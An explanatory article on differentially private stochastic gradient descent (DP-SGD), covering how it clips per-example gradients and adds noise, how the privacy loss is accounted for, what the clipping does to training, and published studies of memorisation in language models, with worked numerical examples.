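# How DP-SGD trains models privately, what it costs and what it needs from a model

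## What DP-SGD promises, and the ordinary training it changes

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, is a method for training machine-learning models, mostly neural networks, on data that should stay confidential. It changes the update at each step of ordinary training by limiting how far any single example can move the model and adding random noise to the combined movement. The training procedure then satisfies a mathematical condition called differential privacy, which means that even someone who sees every parameter of the finished model can learn very little about whether a particular example was in the training data. The form of DP-SGD that most people now use comes from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016).

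### Ordinary minibatch training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, usually written as a single vector θ. For a training example x, the loss ℓ(θ, x) measures how wrong the network's output is. Training searches for a θ that makes the average loss over all N examples small.

The gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ(θ, x), has one entry for each parameter, namely the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. A short move against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Computing the gradient on all N examples before every move would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent draws a small random group of examples, a batch B, and takes the average over the batch as an estimate:

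g = (1/|B|) · Σ ∇ℓ(θ, x), summed over the examples x in B

θ ← θ − η·g

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move. Training then repeats with a new batch, often for many thousands of updates. The training data affect the parameters only through g, so DP-SGD applies its protection to g.

### Backpropagation through two layers

Software finds gradients by backpropagation. The smallest network that shows how this works has two layers with one weight each. The first layer multiplies the input x by w₁ and replaces a negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU) to give h. The second layer multiplies h by w₂ to give the output, and the loss is half the squared difference between the output and a target. During this forward pass, the software records each operation and its inputs in a computational graph.

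Let w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, and take an example with x = 2 and target 1. The forward pass gives h = 1, an output of 3 and a loss of 2. Backpropagation then follows the graph in reverse, multiplying derivatives. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is the output minus the target, 3 − 1 = 2. Multiplying this by h gives the gradient for w₂, 2 × 1 = 2. To continue back to w₁, we multiply the output derivative by w₂, which gives 2 × 3 = 6. ReLU leaves this unchanged because its input was positive, and multiplying by x gives the gradient for w₁, 6 × 2 = 12. For both weights, the gradient is the layer's input on the forward pass (its activation) times the gradient that arrives at the layer's output on the backward pass (its output gradient). Every operation along the path must have a usable derivative for the gradient to reach the weights before it.

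A second example, with x = 1 and target 3.5, has a gradient of (−6, −1) for (w₁, w₂). The first example's gradient is (12, 2), so the average is (3, 0.5). Ordinary software returns only this average. The first example's gradient has a length of about 12.2, four times that of the average, but you can't work that out from the average alone.

Software works this way partly because the programmer gives it one number to differentiate, the average loss of the batch, which has exactly one derivative per parameter. It is also faster. In a layer of realistic width, the activations of the whole batch form one matrix and the output gradients form another, and a single matrix multiplication computes the products and adds them up across examples without storing the separate terms. Storing them would multiply the memory needed for gradients by the number of examples, so a model with a billion parameters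 and a batch of 1,000 would need room for a trillion numbers. DP-SGD needs at least the length of each term, and much of the extra time and memory it uses comes from this requirement.

### Why trained models leak

Averaging does not stop a model from absorbing individual examples. Some much simpler models reveal them directly. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014) gives the example of the median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. The median is typically one of the data points, so publishing it may reveal somebody's record.

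In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in OLMo 2 32B, a language model whose training data are public. They gave it 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in that data, and it produced the next 50 exactly for 0.74% of the passages. A good model can also guess some text it has never seen, so they ran the same test on 5,000 passages from entries dated after the training cutoff. This control put the false-alarm rate at 0.04%, and even that came from one match, which turned out to be text the model had seen. When the test required only the next 10 tokens, the rates were 7.54% for the training passages and 1.84% for the control, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation in this shorter test was the model guessing predictable text.

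An average over Wikipedia is a poor guide to the worst cases. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B by scoring every passage of *The Da Vinci Code* against a later book by the same author that the model could not have trained on. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel. Most of this would be very hard to extract. Only 12.3% of the book is in passages that 100,000 attempts would almost certainly reproduce word for word.

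### The definition of differential privacy

Training is random, since the starting parameters, the batches and (in DP-SGD) the noise all come from random draws. A dataset therefore leads to a probability distribution over finished models. Differential privacy compares two such distributions. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbouring if one is a copy of the other with a single example added or removed. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every neighbouring pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

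Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S can be any set of models an observer might care about, such as all those that complete a certain sentence with Alice's phone number. Either dataset can be D, so the condition limits how far a probability can fall as well as rise.

At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7. If training without Alice's record had a 1% chance of producing a model that reveals the number, training with it has a chance of at most about 2.7%, plus δ. Ignoring δ, an observer who starts at even odds on whether Alice's record was in the data can end up at most 73% sure. The factor grows quickly with ε, reaching 7.4 at ε = 2 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) report in *How to DP-fy ML* that people who publish simple database statistics typically choose an ε below 1, while those who train deep learning models usually accept values up to 10.

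The term δ allows a small chance that the e^ε bound fails. In the worst case the definition permits, each of n records has probability δ of being revealed in full, which would expose δ·n people on average. The usual advice is therefore to keep δ far below 1/n. The Gaussian noise in DP-SGD fails more gradually, because when the bound fails at the stated ε, it still holds at a somewhat larger ε.

The definition suits machine learning for two reasons. First, nothing anyone later does with the model can weaken the guarantee unless they use the private data again. Second, the bound holds even against the attacker Abadi and colleagues consider, who knows the training procedure, has the model's parameters, and controls some or even all of the other training examples.

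Published values of ε are not always comparable, because some researchers call two datasets neighbouring when one example *replaces* another. A replacement amounts to one removal and one addition, so a given ε is a roughly twice as strong guarantee under this definition.

### Sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism

To see where the noise comes from, suppose a hospital wants to publish the total of its patients' bills. Adding a patient raises the total by the amount of that patient's bill, which has no upper limit. The hospital can set one by counting every bill above $10,000 as $10,000. Adding or removing one patient then changes the total by at most $10,000. The most that a computed quantity can change when one example joins or leaves the data is called its sensitivity. It is a worst case over all possible datasets, so it does not depend on this year's bills.

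The Gaussian mechanism adds to the total one random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. Its classical version, which is valid for ε below 1, sets

standard deviation = sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the standard deviation of the noise is about 9.7 times the sensitivity, or $97,000. For 10,000 patients with an average bill of $2,000, the true total is $20 million, and the noise is about half a percent of it. For 100 patients, the total is $200,000, and the same noise is about half of it, which makes the result useless. The amount of noise depends on the cap and the privacy level, not on the number of patients, so the relative error shrinks as the number of patients grows. A lower cap needs less noise but cuts more off the large bills.

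All of this also applies to sums of vectors, with a vector's length (its L2 norm) in place of the size of a bill and a separate draw of noise for each entry. A batch gradient is a sum of per-example gradients. Their lengths have no natural maximum either, so DP-SGD limits each one to a maximum length, the clipping norm C, before adding them up. The noise multiplier σ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by C, and corresponds to the 9.7 above.

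Gaussian noise suits vectors with many entries better than the main alternative, Laplace noise, whose scale depends on the sum of the entries' absolute values instead of the vector's length. For a vector of length 1 with a million equal entries, that sum is 1,000.

DP-SGD adds noise to the gradient sum at each training step. Abadi and colleagues rejected the seemingly simpler option of training as usual and adding noise once, to the finished parameters, because in general nobody has a useful, tight bound on how much one example can change the result of a whole training run, and noise sized for the worst case would make the model useless. One example's effect on a single gradient sum is much easier to bound. Updating the parameters with the noisy sum causes no further privacy loss, though each new step that uses the data does.

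### What counts as one example

The guarantee protects one example at a time, so what it protects in practice depends on what the trainer counts as an example. In their experiments, Abadi and colleagues counted one image with its label. For VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained with DP-SGD, Google counted a sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2. Such a sequence may hold several short documents or part of a long one. The trainer can instead treat all the data from one user as a single example. In Google's announcement *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) call that the better choice when it is clear which data belong to whom.

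A guarantee for single examples also covers groups of examples, but it weakens quickly as the group grows. If one person contributed k examples, that person's ε is kε, and δ grows by an even larger factor. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues, a user who contributes 20 examples at ε = 2 per example ends up with ε = 40, and e^40 has 18 digits.

Repeated text causes the same problem. The *VaultGemma* technical report (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) notes that a document could enter the training mixture up to seven times and that each repeated sequence counts as a separate unit. For text that appears in seven sequences, the group rule gives ε = 14, a factor of about 1.2 million. Duplicated text especially needs protection, because duplication is among the factors known to make memorisation more likely (*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, 2026).

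In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) tested whether VaultGemma had memorised text repeated across training sequences, which its privacy guarantee does not cover. Google had earlier tested about a million training passages drawn uniformly and found no memorisation. Diwan and colleagues instead chose 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a model with a similar recipe but no DP-SGD. This result is consistent with the guarantee, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the test used the Pile in place of Google's unpublished training data and had no control with unseen text.

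As with passages, if a piece of information occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma's answers will be statistically close to those of a model that never trained on it. If it occurs in many, the model will generally be able to provide it, even if the person concerned wants it kept private. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent inferences about a person that need none of that person's data. NIST, the US standards institute, gave an example in a 2023 draft of what became *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). If differentially private statistics show that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes, anyone can guess that a particular Joe does, even if he was never in the data.

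### Where the method came from

Bassily and colleagues credit Williams and McSherry with the first study of gradient descent with noisy updates. *Stochastic gradient descent with differentially private updates* (Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate, 2013) was among the papers that extended the idea to stochastic gradient descent, using small batches that shared no examples. Bassily and colleagues removed that restriction by drawing one example at random at each step. Any given example is probably absent from a given step, so each step reveals less about it and the algorithm can run for many more steps. They proved that the algorithm's error is close to the lowest any private method can reach, but only for convex losses (bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also the global minimum) whose gradients have a known maximum length. A deep network's loss is usually not convex, and its gradients have no known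 maximum length. Abadi and colleagues imposed a maximum by clipping every per-example gradient, and they found a much tighter way to bound the total privacy loss over a run. This let them train networks with up to millions of parameters on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, at single-digit values of ε.

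## One training step: clip each example's gradient, add the gradients up, add noise

DP-SGD uses a noisy average of clipped gradients where ordinary training uses the batch's average gradient. The steps below follow the algorithm Abadi and colleagues published.

### The update rule

Before training starts, the trainer fixes the learning rate η, the clipping norm C, the number of steps, an expected batch size L and the noise multiplier σ, which follows from the privacy target. The parameters θ start at random values. Each step then has seven parts:

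1. **Draw the batch.** Put each of the N training examples into the batch B independently, with probability q = L/N.
2. **Compute per-example gradients.** For every example xᵢ in B, compute gᵢ = ∇ℓ(θ, xᵢ).
3. **Clip.** Replace gᵢ by ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C), where ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of gᵢ.
4. **Add up.** S = Σ ḡᵢ, over the examples in B.
5. **Add noise.** S̃ = S + N(0, σ²C²I).
6. **Divide.** g̃ = S̃ / L.
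7. **Update.** θ ← θ − η·g̃.

If a gradient's length is at most C, the maximum in the clipping formula is 1 and the gradient stays unchanged. If it is longer, the division shrinks it to length C without changing its direction.

The expression N(0, σ²C²I) means a separate normal draw for every coordinate, each with standard deviation σC. Even coordinates where the sum is zero need noise. In a language model, the parameters for a rare word may get no gradient from a batch without that word, and some optimisers skip such parameters to save time. If they get no noise either, anyone who sees the update can tell that the word was absent, and Ponomareva and colleagues warn that this voids the privacy guarantee.

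DP-SGD adds noise once per batch. When a batch is too large to fit in memory, the software can split it into smaller physical batches, keep a running total of the clipped gradients, and add noise only when the total is complete.

### One step with numbers

Take a model with two parameters, and let C = 1, σ = 1 and L = 4. Suppose the draw happens to produce four examples.

| Gradient | Length | After clipping |
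|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |

The clipped gradients add up to (0.3, 1.0), and dividing by 4 gives a mean of (0.075, 0.25). The noise on the sum has a standard deviation of σC = 1 in each coordinate, so the noise on the mean has a standard deviation of 0.25. If the two draws are 0.8 and −0.5, the noise is about as large as the summed gradient. The noisy sum is then (1.1, 0.5) and the noisy mean is (0.275, 0.125). With η = 0.1, the parameters move by (−0.0275, −0.0125), whereas without noise they would have moved by (−0.0075, −0.025).

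Now suppose that L = 4,000 and the batch holds 4,000 examples in the same mix. The clipped sum is (300, 1,000), and the mean is still (0.075, 0.25). As with the hospital's bills, the noise on the sum stays the same, so on the mean it falls to 0.00025. (If the larger batch comes from the same dataset, q rises and σ has to rise somewhat to keep the same ε.)

### Why clipping comes before averaging

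Removing the example with gradient (3, 4) changes the clipped sum from (0.3, 1.0) to (−0.3, 0.2), a difference of (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Because of clipping, removing any one example changes the sum by at most C and the mean by at most C/L = 0.25.

That last figure depends on dividing by the fixed number L. Each example is included in the batch independently at random, so the batch size varies, and dividing by the actual size would let one example change the weight of all the others. In the step above, the mean after the removal would be (−0.3, 0.2)/3 instead of (−0.3, 0.2)/4, and the change would be 0.253, just over the limit. The change could be as large as 2C/L. For example, if three of four clipped gradients of length 1 point one way and the fourth points the opposite way, the mean has length 0.5 with the fourth and 1 without it.

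Many people who train networks without privacy also clip gradients, to keep training stable. Abadi and colleagues remark that clipping the batch average is usually enough for that purpose. For privacy, averaging before clipping is far worse than clipping each gradient first. The average of the four unclipped gradients is (0.675, 0.8), with a length of 1.05, so clipping it to length 1 gives about (0.645, 0.764). Without the example (3, 4), and still dividing by four, the average is (−0.075, −0.2), which is short enough to need no clipping. Removing that example therefore moves the result by about 1.2, nearly five times the limit of 0.25 that holds when each gradient is clipped first.

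One example can change the clipped average by as much as 2C. Suppose the other gradients in the batch add up to (−4, 0), which gives (−1, 0) after dividing by 4. Adding an example with gradient (8, 0) changes the result to (1, 0). Both vectors have length 1, so clipping leaves them unchanged, and the difference between them is 2C. A large batch doesn't help, because a single unclipped gradient can be long enough to outweigh any number of others. To cover a sensitivity of 2C, the noise on the average would need a standard deviation of 2σC = 2. That is 8 times the noise in the worked step and 8,000 times the noise in the step with 4,000 examples.

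To save time, the software library TensorFlow Privacy offers an intermediate version that splits the batch into groups of k examples and clips the average gradient of each group. Ponomareva and colleagues calculate that this needs noise with a standard deviation 2k times as large for the same guarantee. The extra noise does not protect whole groups, because the groups normally change from step to step.

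Averaging gradients within an example before clipping does not weaken the privacy guarantee. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) describes a technique from De and colleagues that makes several altered copies of each image, averages their gradients, and then clips the average. The image still contributes one vector no longer than C, however many copies are made.

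### What clipping does to the direction of the step

Clipping introduces a systematic error, called clipping bias, that larger batches don't remove. In the worked step, the true average gradient is (0.675, 0.8) and the clipped average is (0.075, 0.25). The clipped average is shorter, which a larger learning rate could make up for, but it also points about 23 degrees away from the true average. With 4,000 examples in the same mix, the noise nearly disappears, but the 23-degree error remains.

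It arises because clipping gives the examples unequal weights. Clipping multiplies each gradient by a factor between 0 and 1, and *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) analyses it as a form of re-weighting. In the worked step, the factors are 0.2 for (3, 4), 0.5 for (0, −2), and 1 for the other two. Long gradients often come from examples that the model fits badly, so clipping tends to reduce the influence of those examples.

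A model with a single parameter shows how clipping can bias training. Suppose the loss on an example with value x is half of (θ − x)², so the gradient is θ − x and the best θ is the average of the data. If two thirds of the examples have the value 0 and one third have the value 9, the best θ is 3. With clipping at C = 1 and no noise, θ settles at 0.5 instead. When θ is between 0 and 1, the examples at 0 have gradient θ, and those at 9 have a clipped gradient of −1. There are twice as many examples at 0, so the gradients cancel when 2θ = 1. More steps, larger batches and smaller learning rates don't correct this error. The bias disappears here only if C is at least 6, the length of the longest gradient at θ = 3.

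Clipping may distort the total gradient less in real networks than in this example, where a few long gradients all point the same way. If gradients spread evenly on both sides of their average, the distortions tend to cancel. Ponomareva and colleagues cite Chen and others, who proved that DP-SGD approaches a point of zero gradient when the gradient distribution is symmetric, and who found nearly symmetric gradients in image networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR. These results are less reassuring for data with a small, unusual subgroup, whose gradients may well be long and similar to each other.

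### Choosing the clipping norm

The value of ε does not depend on C, since the noise grows in proportion to it. The choice of C therefore affects only the quality of the model. The same four gradients with different values of C give the following results, with σ = 1 and L = 4:

| C | Clipped mean | Angle from the true mean | Noise on each coordinate of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.075, 0.175) | 17° | 0.125 |
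| 1 | (0.075, 0.25) | 23° | 0.25 |
| 2 | (0.225, 0.2) | 8° | 0.5 |
| 5 | (0.675, 0.8) | 0° | 1.25 |
| 10 | (0.675, 0.8) | 0° | 2.5 |

Raising the clipping threshold C above 5 only adds noise. Lowering it below 5 reduces the noise but turns the step away from the true gradient. The angle between the two doesn't always grow as C falls. For example, it is smaller at C = 0.5 than at C = 1.

When C is 0.5 or less, every clipped gradient has length C, so lowering C further doesn't change the direction of their mean. Halving C halves both the clipped mean and the noise, and doubling the learning rate restores exactly the same step. This explains a pattern that Kurakin and colleagues found in private image training and Ponomareva and colleagues reproduce. Over a wide range of settings, accuracy stayed the same as long as the product of C and the learning rate did. Accuracy collapsed when C rose above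 the typical gradient length, because the noise kept growing and the gradients did not. A C that is too small is therefore safer than one that is too large.

Abadi and colleagues suggested clipping at the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training, which would be 1.5 in the worked step. In their experiments they clipped at 4 on MNIST and at 3 on CIFAR-10. The rule is simple but has two drawbacks. Gradient lengths change during training, so a single median does not suit every stage. The median also comes from the private data, and looking it up uses those data in a way that the noise in DP-SGD does not protect. Computing the median on similar public data, where they exist, avoids the second problem.

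Ponomareva and colleagues recommend a search instead. The trainer sets σ to zero, trains with clipping norms such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and picks the smallest one that makes the model only slightly worse. Retuning the learning rate afterwards usually recovers most of the lost performance. The search also uses the data, so the trainer has to account for it or at least report it. A good clipping norm doesn't reliably carry over from one project to another. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* found that the common practice of using the same clipping norm and batch size for every task reduces performance, especially when moving between loose and tight privacy or between plentiful and limited computing power.

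Automatic clipping, proposed by Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022), avoids the search for C by removing it. It replaces every gradient g with g/(‖g‖ + r), where r is a small positive constant. The result is always shorter than 1, so the sensitivity is at most 1, and the learning rate takes over the role of C. However, this method lengthens very short gradients. With r = 0.1, a gradient of length 0.01 grows about ninefold to 0.09, so examples that the model already fits well regain some influence. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) describes a later method, DP-PSAC, which multiplies the gradient by C/(‖g‖ + r/(‖g‖ + r)). With C = 1 and the same r, it changes the length of that gradient only from 0.01 to about 0.011 and still brings long gradients to a length of almost 1.

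### Adjusting the clipping norm during training

Since gradient lengths change, C could change with them. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues developed the best-known method for this in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (2019). They worked on federated learning, in which phones or other devices train on their own data and send in only the resulting changes to the model, so one "example" is a user's whole update. Suitable clipping norms varied widely between tasks. The fixed values they compared ran from 0.22 to 0.95 for one task and from 16 to 135 for another.

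Their method aims for a chosen quantile γ of the update lengths. With γ = 0.5, half of the updates should be longer than C. After each step, the server estimates the fraction b of updates that were no longer than C, and sets

C ← C · exp(−η_C·(b − γ)).

C falls when too many updates escape clipping, which puts b above γ, and rises when too few do. In the worked step, two of the four gradients have length at most 1, so b = 0.5 and C doesn't change. The formula multiplies C instead of adding to it, so it works even when the starting value is wrong by orders of magnitude. Andrew and colleagues used η_C = 0.2 and started at a low value, C = 0.1, because starting too high would add too much noise in the early steps. While every update is longer than C, C grows by about 10.5% a step, which makes it ten times larger in 23 steps.

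The fraction b is computed from private data, so it needs noise too. Each user contributes only one bit to it, so the noise can be large compared with any one user's contribution. For batches of 100 users, Andrew and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the count, which keeps the error in b below 0.1 about 95% of the time. To keep the overall guarantee at σ = 1, they have to raise the noise multiplier for the updates from 1 to 1.005.

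On five of the six tasks, aiming for the median did as well as the best fixed C chosen in hindsight, so the gain is mostly convenience. Ponomareva and colleagues say that a carefully tuned fixed C usually produces an equally good model and is simpler to implement.

Adaptive clipping does not remove the bias either. Suppose C is set to the median gradient length. In the one-parameter model, that median is θ whenever θ is between 0 and 4.5, because two thirds of the examples are at 0. The gradients at 0 then pull θ down twice as hard as those at 9 pull it up, so θ and C both fall towards 0. The outcome is worse than with C fixed at 1, and the examples at 9 end up with almost no influence. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) proves for the general case that clipping at a fixed quantile has a bias that prevents convergence, much as a constant C does.

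Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, observed the same thing in trained models. Adaptive clipping often shrank C to tiny values that suited a well-fitted majority, and accuracy for everyone else fell significantly. They propose bounding how C may adapt. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes changing the quantile gradually during training. In the one-parameter model, raising it from the median to the 70th percentile would let θ reach 3, with C settling at 6. The noise would then be scaled to C = 6, so choosing the quantile involves the same compromise as choosing C.

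*SlaClip* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) obtains more information about gradient lengths without a separate measurement. A gradient shorter than C leaves room for extra coordinates, so SlaClip appends a few to each clipped gradient and fills more of them the shorter the gradient is, with values small enough that the extended vector is still no longer than C. DP-SGD then adds up the extended vectors and adds noise as usual. The extra coordinates of the noisy sum show roughly how many gradients fall into each range of lengths, and SlaClip uses them to adjust both C and the fraction of gradients to clip. The noise depends on the length of the vectors and not on how many coordinates they have, so the privacy loss is the same as for ordinary DP-SGD. In the paper's main comparison, SlaClip had the best or second-best accuracy of the private methods in every setting, and it was less sensitive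 to the starting value of C.

### What can be done with the noisy gradient for free

Later calculations cannot weaken the privacy guarantee unless they use the private data again. This rule is called post-processing, and it covers each noisy gradient as well as the finished model. To prove it, let M be the private procedure and h any function of its output. Then h(M(D)) lies in a set S exactly when M(D) lies in the set of outputs that h maps into S. The definition of differential privacy covers every set of outputs, so the same ε and δ apply to h(M(D)).

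The parameter update can therefore follow a more complex rule than θ ← θ − η·g̃. Momentum, for instance, moves the parameters along a running average of recent gradients. If that average contains only noisy gradients, the privacy guarantee does not change. This reasoning does not apply to the fraction b in adaptive clipping, which is computed from the gradients before noise is added.

The same reasoning applies to Adam, an optimiser many people use for language models. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so parameters with small gradients move about as far as those with large ones. DP-Adam computes both averages from g̃, so it has the same ε as DP-SGD with the same σ, sampling rate and number of steps.

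Adam may still work less well with privacy than without it. Suppose two parameters have steady gradients of 0.01 and 0.1. Without noise, Adam divides each gradient by its size, so both parameters move equally far. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 adds 0.0625 to the average square of each gradient. Adam divides by the square root of that average, so the divisors become about 0.25 and 0.27. The second parameter now moves about nine times as far as the first, close to the ten times of plain DP-SGD, because the noise hides most of the difference in gradient size that Adam is meant to correct.

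The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Ponomareva and colleagues cite experiments by Li and others in which DP-Adam did worse than DP-SGD on tasks where ordinary Adam beats ordinary SGD, especially when the noise was strong. Andrew and colleagues also found adaptive learning rates less effective with noise. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It mathematically compares DP-SGD with DP-SignSGD, a simpler relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each coordinate, so it does not directly contradict experiments with Adam itself. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest keeping Adam if it is much better than SGD on the same task without privacy, and using DP-SGD, possibly with momentum, if the two are close.

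Post-processing can also remove some of the noise. The noise is independent from step to step, while the true gradient usually changes slowly, so averaging over time reduces the noise more than the gradient. If each step uses nine tenths of the previous average and one tenth of the new noisy gradient, the noise in a single step falls to about 23% of its original size, and a constant gradient stays the same. The average keeps the slowly varying part of the noise, and it lags behind when the gradient changes direction.

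*Enhancing DPSGD via Per-Sample Momentum and Low-Pass Filtering* (Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues, 2026) combines a filter of this kind with averaging before the clipping. For each example in the batch, the method averages the example's gradients at the last k versions of the parameters, then clips the average. This reduces random variation between gradients, which earlier work had identified as a source of clipping bias. Each example still contributes a single vector no longer than C, so the sensitivity stays the same. The averaging takes more computation, because it needs k gradients for each example where DP-SGD needs one.

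They tested the method on a Vision Transformer, an image network, which they trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. It reached 40.96% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 35.74% for DP-SGD, and 51.47% at ε = 8, compared with 47.74%. At ε = 1, an earlier method that only filters the noise reached 35.84%, almost the same as DP-SGD. Another that averages each example's gradients but lacks the filter reached 11.55%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. The method also had an advantage when they fine-tuned a language model, though not in every test. On SST-2, which tests whether a sentence is positive or negative, plain DP-SGD was slightly more accurate at ε = 8, with 90.83% against 90.39%.

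These gains start from a low baseline. Bao and Bindschaedler report that De and colleagues reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, also without pre-training, by using a different network, large batches and the averaging over altered copies described above. It is unclear whether the newer method would improve a setup that strong. Bao and Bindschaedler also repeated the experiments behind 11 recent techniques for private training. They reproduced the published results of all 11, but only 7 gave the full improvement claimed when tested on other datasets or networks.

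## Choosing the noise and totalling the privacy loss over a run

A trainer usually starts from a privacy target, such as ε = 2 with δ = 10⁻⁵, and has to find a noise multiplier σ that meets it for a given sampling rate q and number of steps T. The calculation that connects these quantities, called the accountant, takes σ, q, T and δ and returns ε, so software has to search for σ. Since ε falls as σ rises, the software raises σ if ε is too high, lowers it if ε is too low, and soon finds the smallest σ that meets the target.

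### The privacy loss of one step

Suppose first that every batch contains the whole dataset. An observer who knows everyone else's gradients can subtract them from the noisy sum. In units of C, and along the direction of Alice's gradient, this leaves a single number z. It comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, whose mean is 1 if Alice's record is in the data (and her gradient has the full length C) and 0 if it isn't. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities is the privacy loss, which measures how strongly z points to her presence:

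loss(z) = (z − ½) / σ²

At σ = 4, with Alice in the data, the loss has an average of about 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so a single step reveals very little. But losses add up over the steps of training, because the probabilities of independent noise draws multiply. After 10,000 steps, the total loss has an average of 312.5 and a standard deviation of 25. With δ = 10⁻⁵, this puts ε above 400, which gives no meaningful protection.

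### Amplification by sampling

Random batches make the guarantee useful. At q = 0.01, Alice's record is absent from about 99% of the steps, and the observer doesn't know which ones.

To see how much this helps, let P₀ be the probability that a step's output lies in some set when Alice is not in the batch, and P₁ the same probability when she is. Suppose the noise alone makes the step (ε, δ)-differentially private, so P₁ ≤ e^ε·P₀ + δ. If her record enters the batch with probability q, the overall probability is

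(1 − q)·P₀ + q·P₁ ≤ (1 + q(e^ε − 1))·P₀ + qδ.

The step's ε therefore shrinks to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), which is close to qε when ε is small, and its δ shrinks to qδ. For ε = 1 and q = 0.01, the new ε is 0.017. A similar argument covers the opposite direction, where the probability without Alice is larger. This effect is called amplification by sampling. It depends on keeping the batches secret, because only the original, weaker guarantee holds against someone who learns which examples were in each batch.

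Amplification also needs enough noise. At σ = 4, an output of z = 5 is 1.32 times as likely if Alice is in the batch, and sampling reduces this ratio to 1.003. At σ = 0.5, an output of z = 2 is about 400 times as likely if she is in the batch, and the ratio is still 5 after sampling. When an output would almost never occur without her record, seeing it shows that her record was in the batch, even if her record is rarely sampled.

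*Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) plots the σ needed to meet a fixed privacy target over 10,000 steps as q varies. As q decreases, σ falls roughly in proportion until σ is slightly below 1. After that, σ falls much more slowly, so making batches smaller reduces the required noise only slightly.

### Composition and the moments accountant

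The simplest way to total the privacy loss is to add up the ε of every step. This gives a valid but very loose bound, because it assumes every step's loss is as large as the guarantee allows. The losses vary around a small average, and many are negative, so they partly cancel. As long as the average is small enough, the total over T steps grows roughly with √T instead of T. An earlier result, the strong composition theorem, uses this cancellation to give a tighter bound, but it takes into account only the ε and δ of each step, not the shape of the noise.

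Abadi and colleagues obtained a much better total by using that shape. Their moments accountant computes, for a range of positive numbers λ, the log moment of one step's loss:

α(λ) = ln E[exp(λ · loss)]

E is the average over the randomness of the step, and α(λ) is the largest log moment that any pair of neighbouring datasets can produce. The exponential gives large losses extra weight, and a larger λ increases that weight. Since the losses from each step add up, their exponentials multiply and the log moments add up, so T identical steps have a log moment of at most T·α(λ). This bound holds even though each step's gradients depend on the noisy results of earlier steps, because α(λ) is a worst case over those results as well.

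The last part of the calculation turns the log moment into ε and δ. A positive random quantity can exceed a threshold with a probability of at most its average divided by the threshold (Markov's inequality). Applied to exp(λ · loss), this means that the total loss exceeds ε with a probability of at most exp(T·α(λ) − λε). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = (T·α(λ) + ln(1/δ)) / λ.

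Every λ gives a valid guarantee, so the accountant uses the one with the smallest ε.

Abadi and colleagues' main example has q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, or 100 passes over the data. For settings like these, α(λ) is close to q²λ(λ + 1)/(2σ²), so T·α(λ) is about λ(λ + 1)/32, and ln(1/δ) is 11.5. This gives ε = 2.49 at λ = 5, 1.23 at λ = 19 and 1.39 at λ = 32. Abadi and colleagues computed the moments precisely, by numerical integration, and obtained ε = 1.26. For the same run, the strong composition theorem gives 9.34, which makes the factor e^ε in the guarantee about 11,400 instead of 3.5. After 40,000 steps, ε is 2.55 using the moments and 24.22 using strong composition.

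In this range, ε is roughly q·√(2T·ln(1/δ))/σ. Taking four times as many steps doubles ε, and doubling σ halves it. If a trainer doubles the batch size but keeps the same number of passes over the data, q doubles and T halves, so σ has to rise by about 41% to keep ε the same. The noise on the mean gradient still falls by about 29%, because the trainer divides the noise added to the summed gradient by a batch size twice as large.

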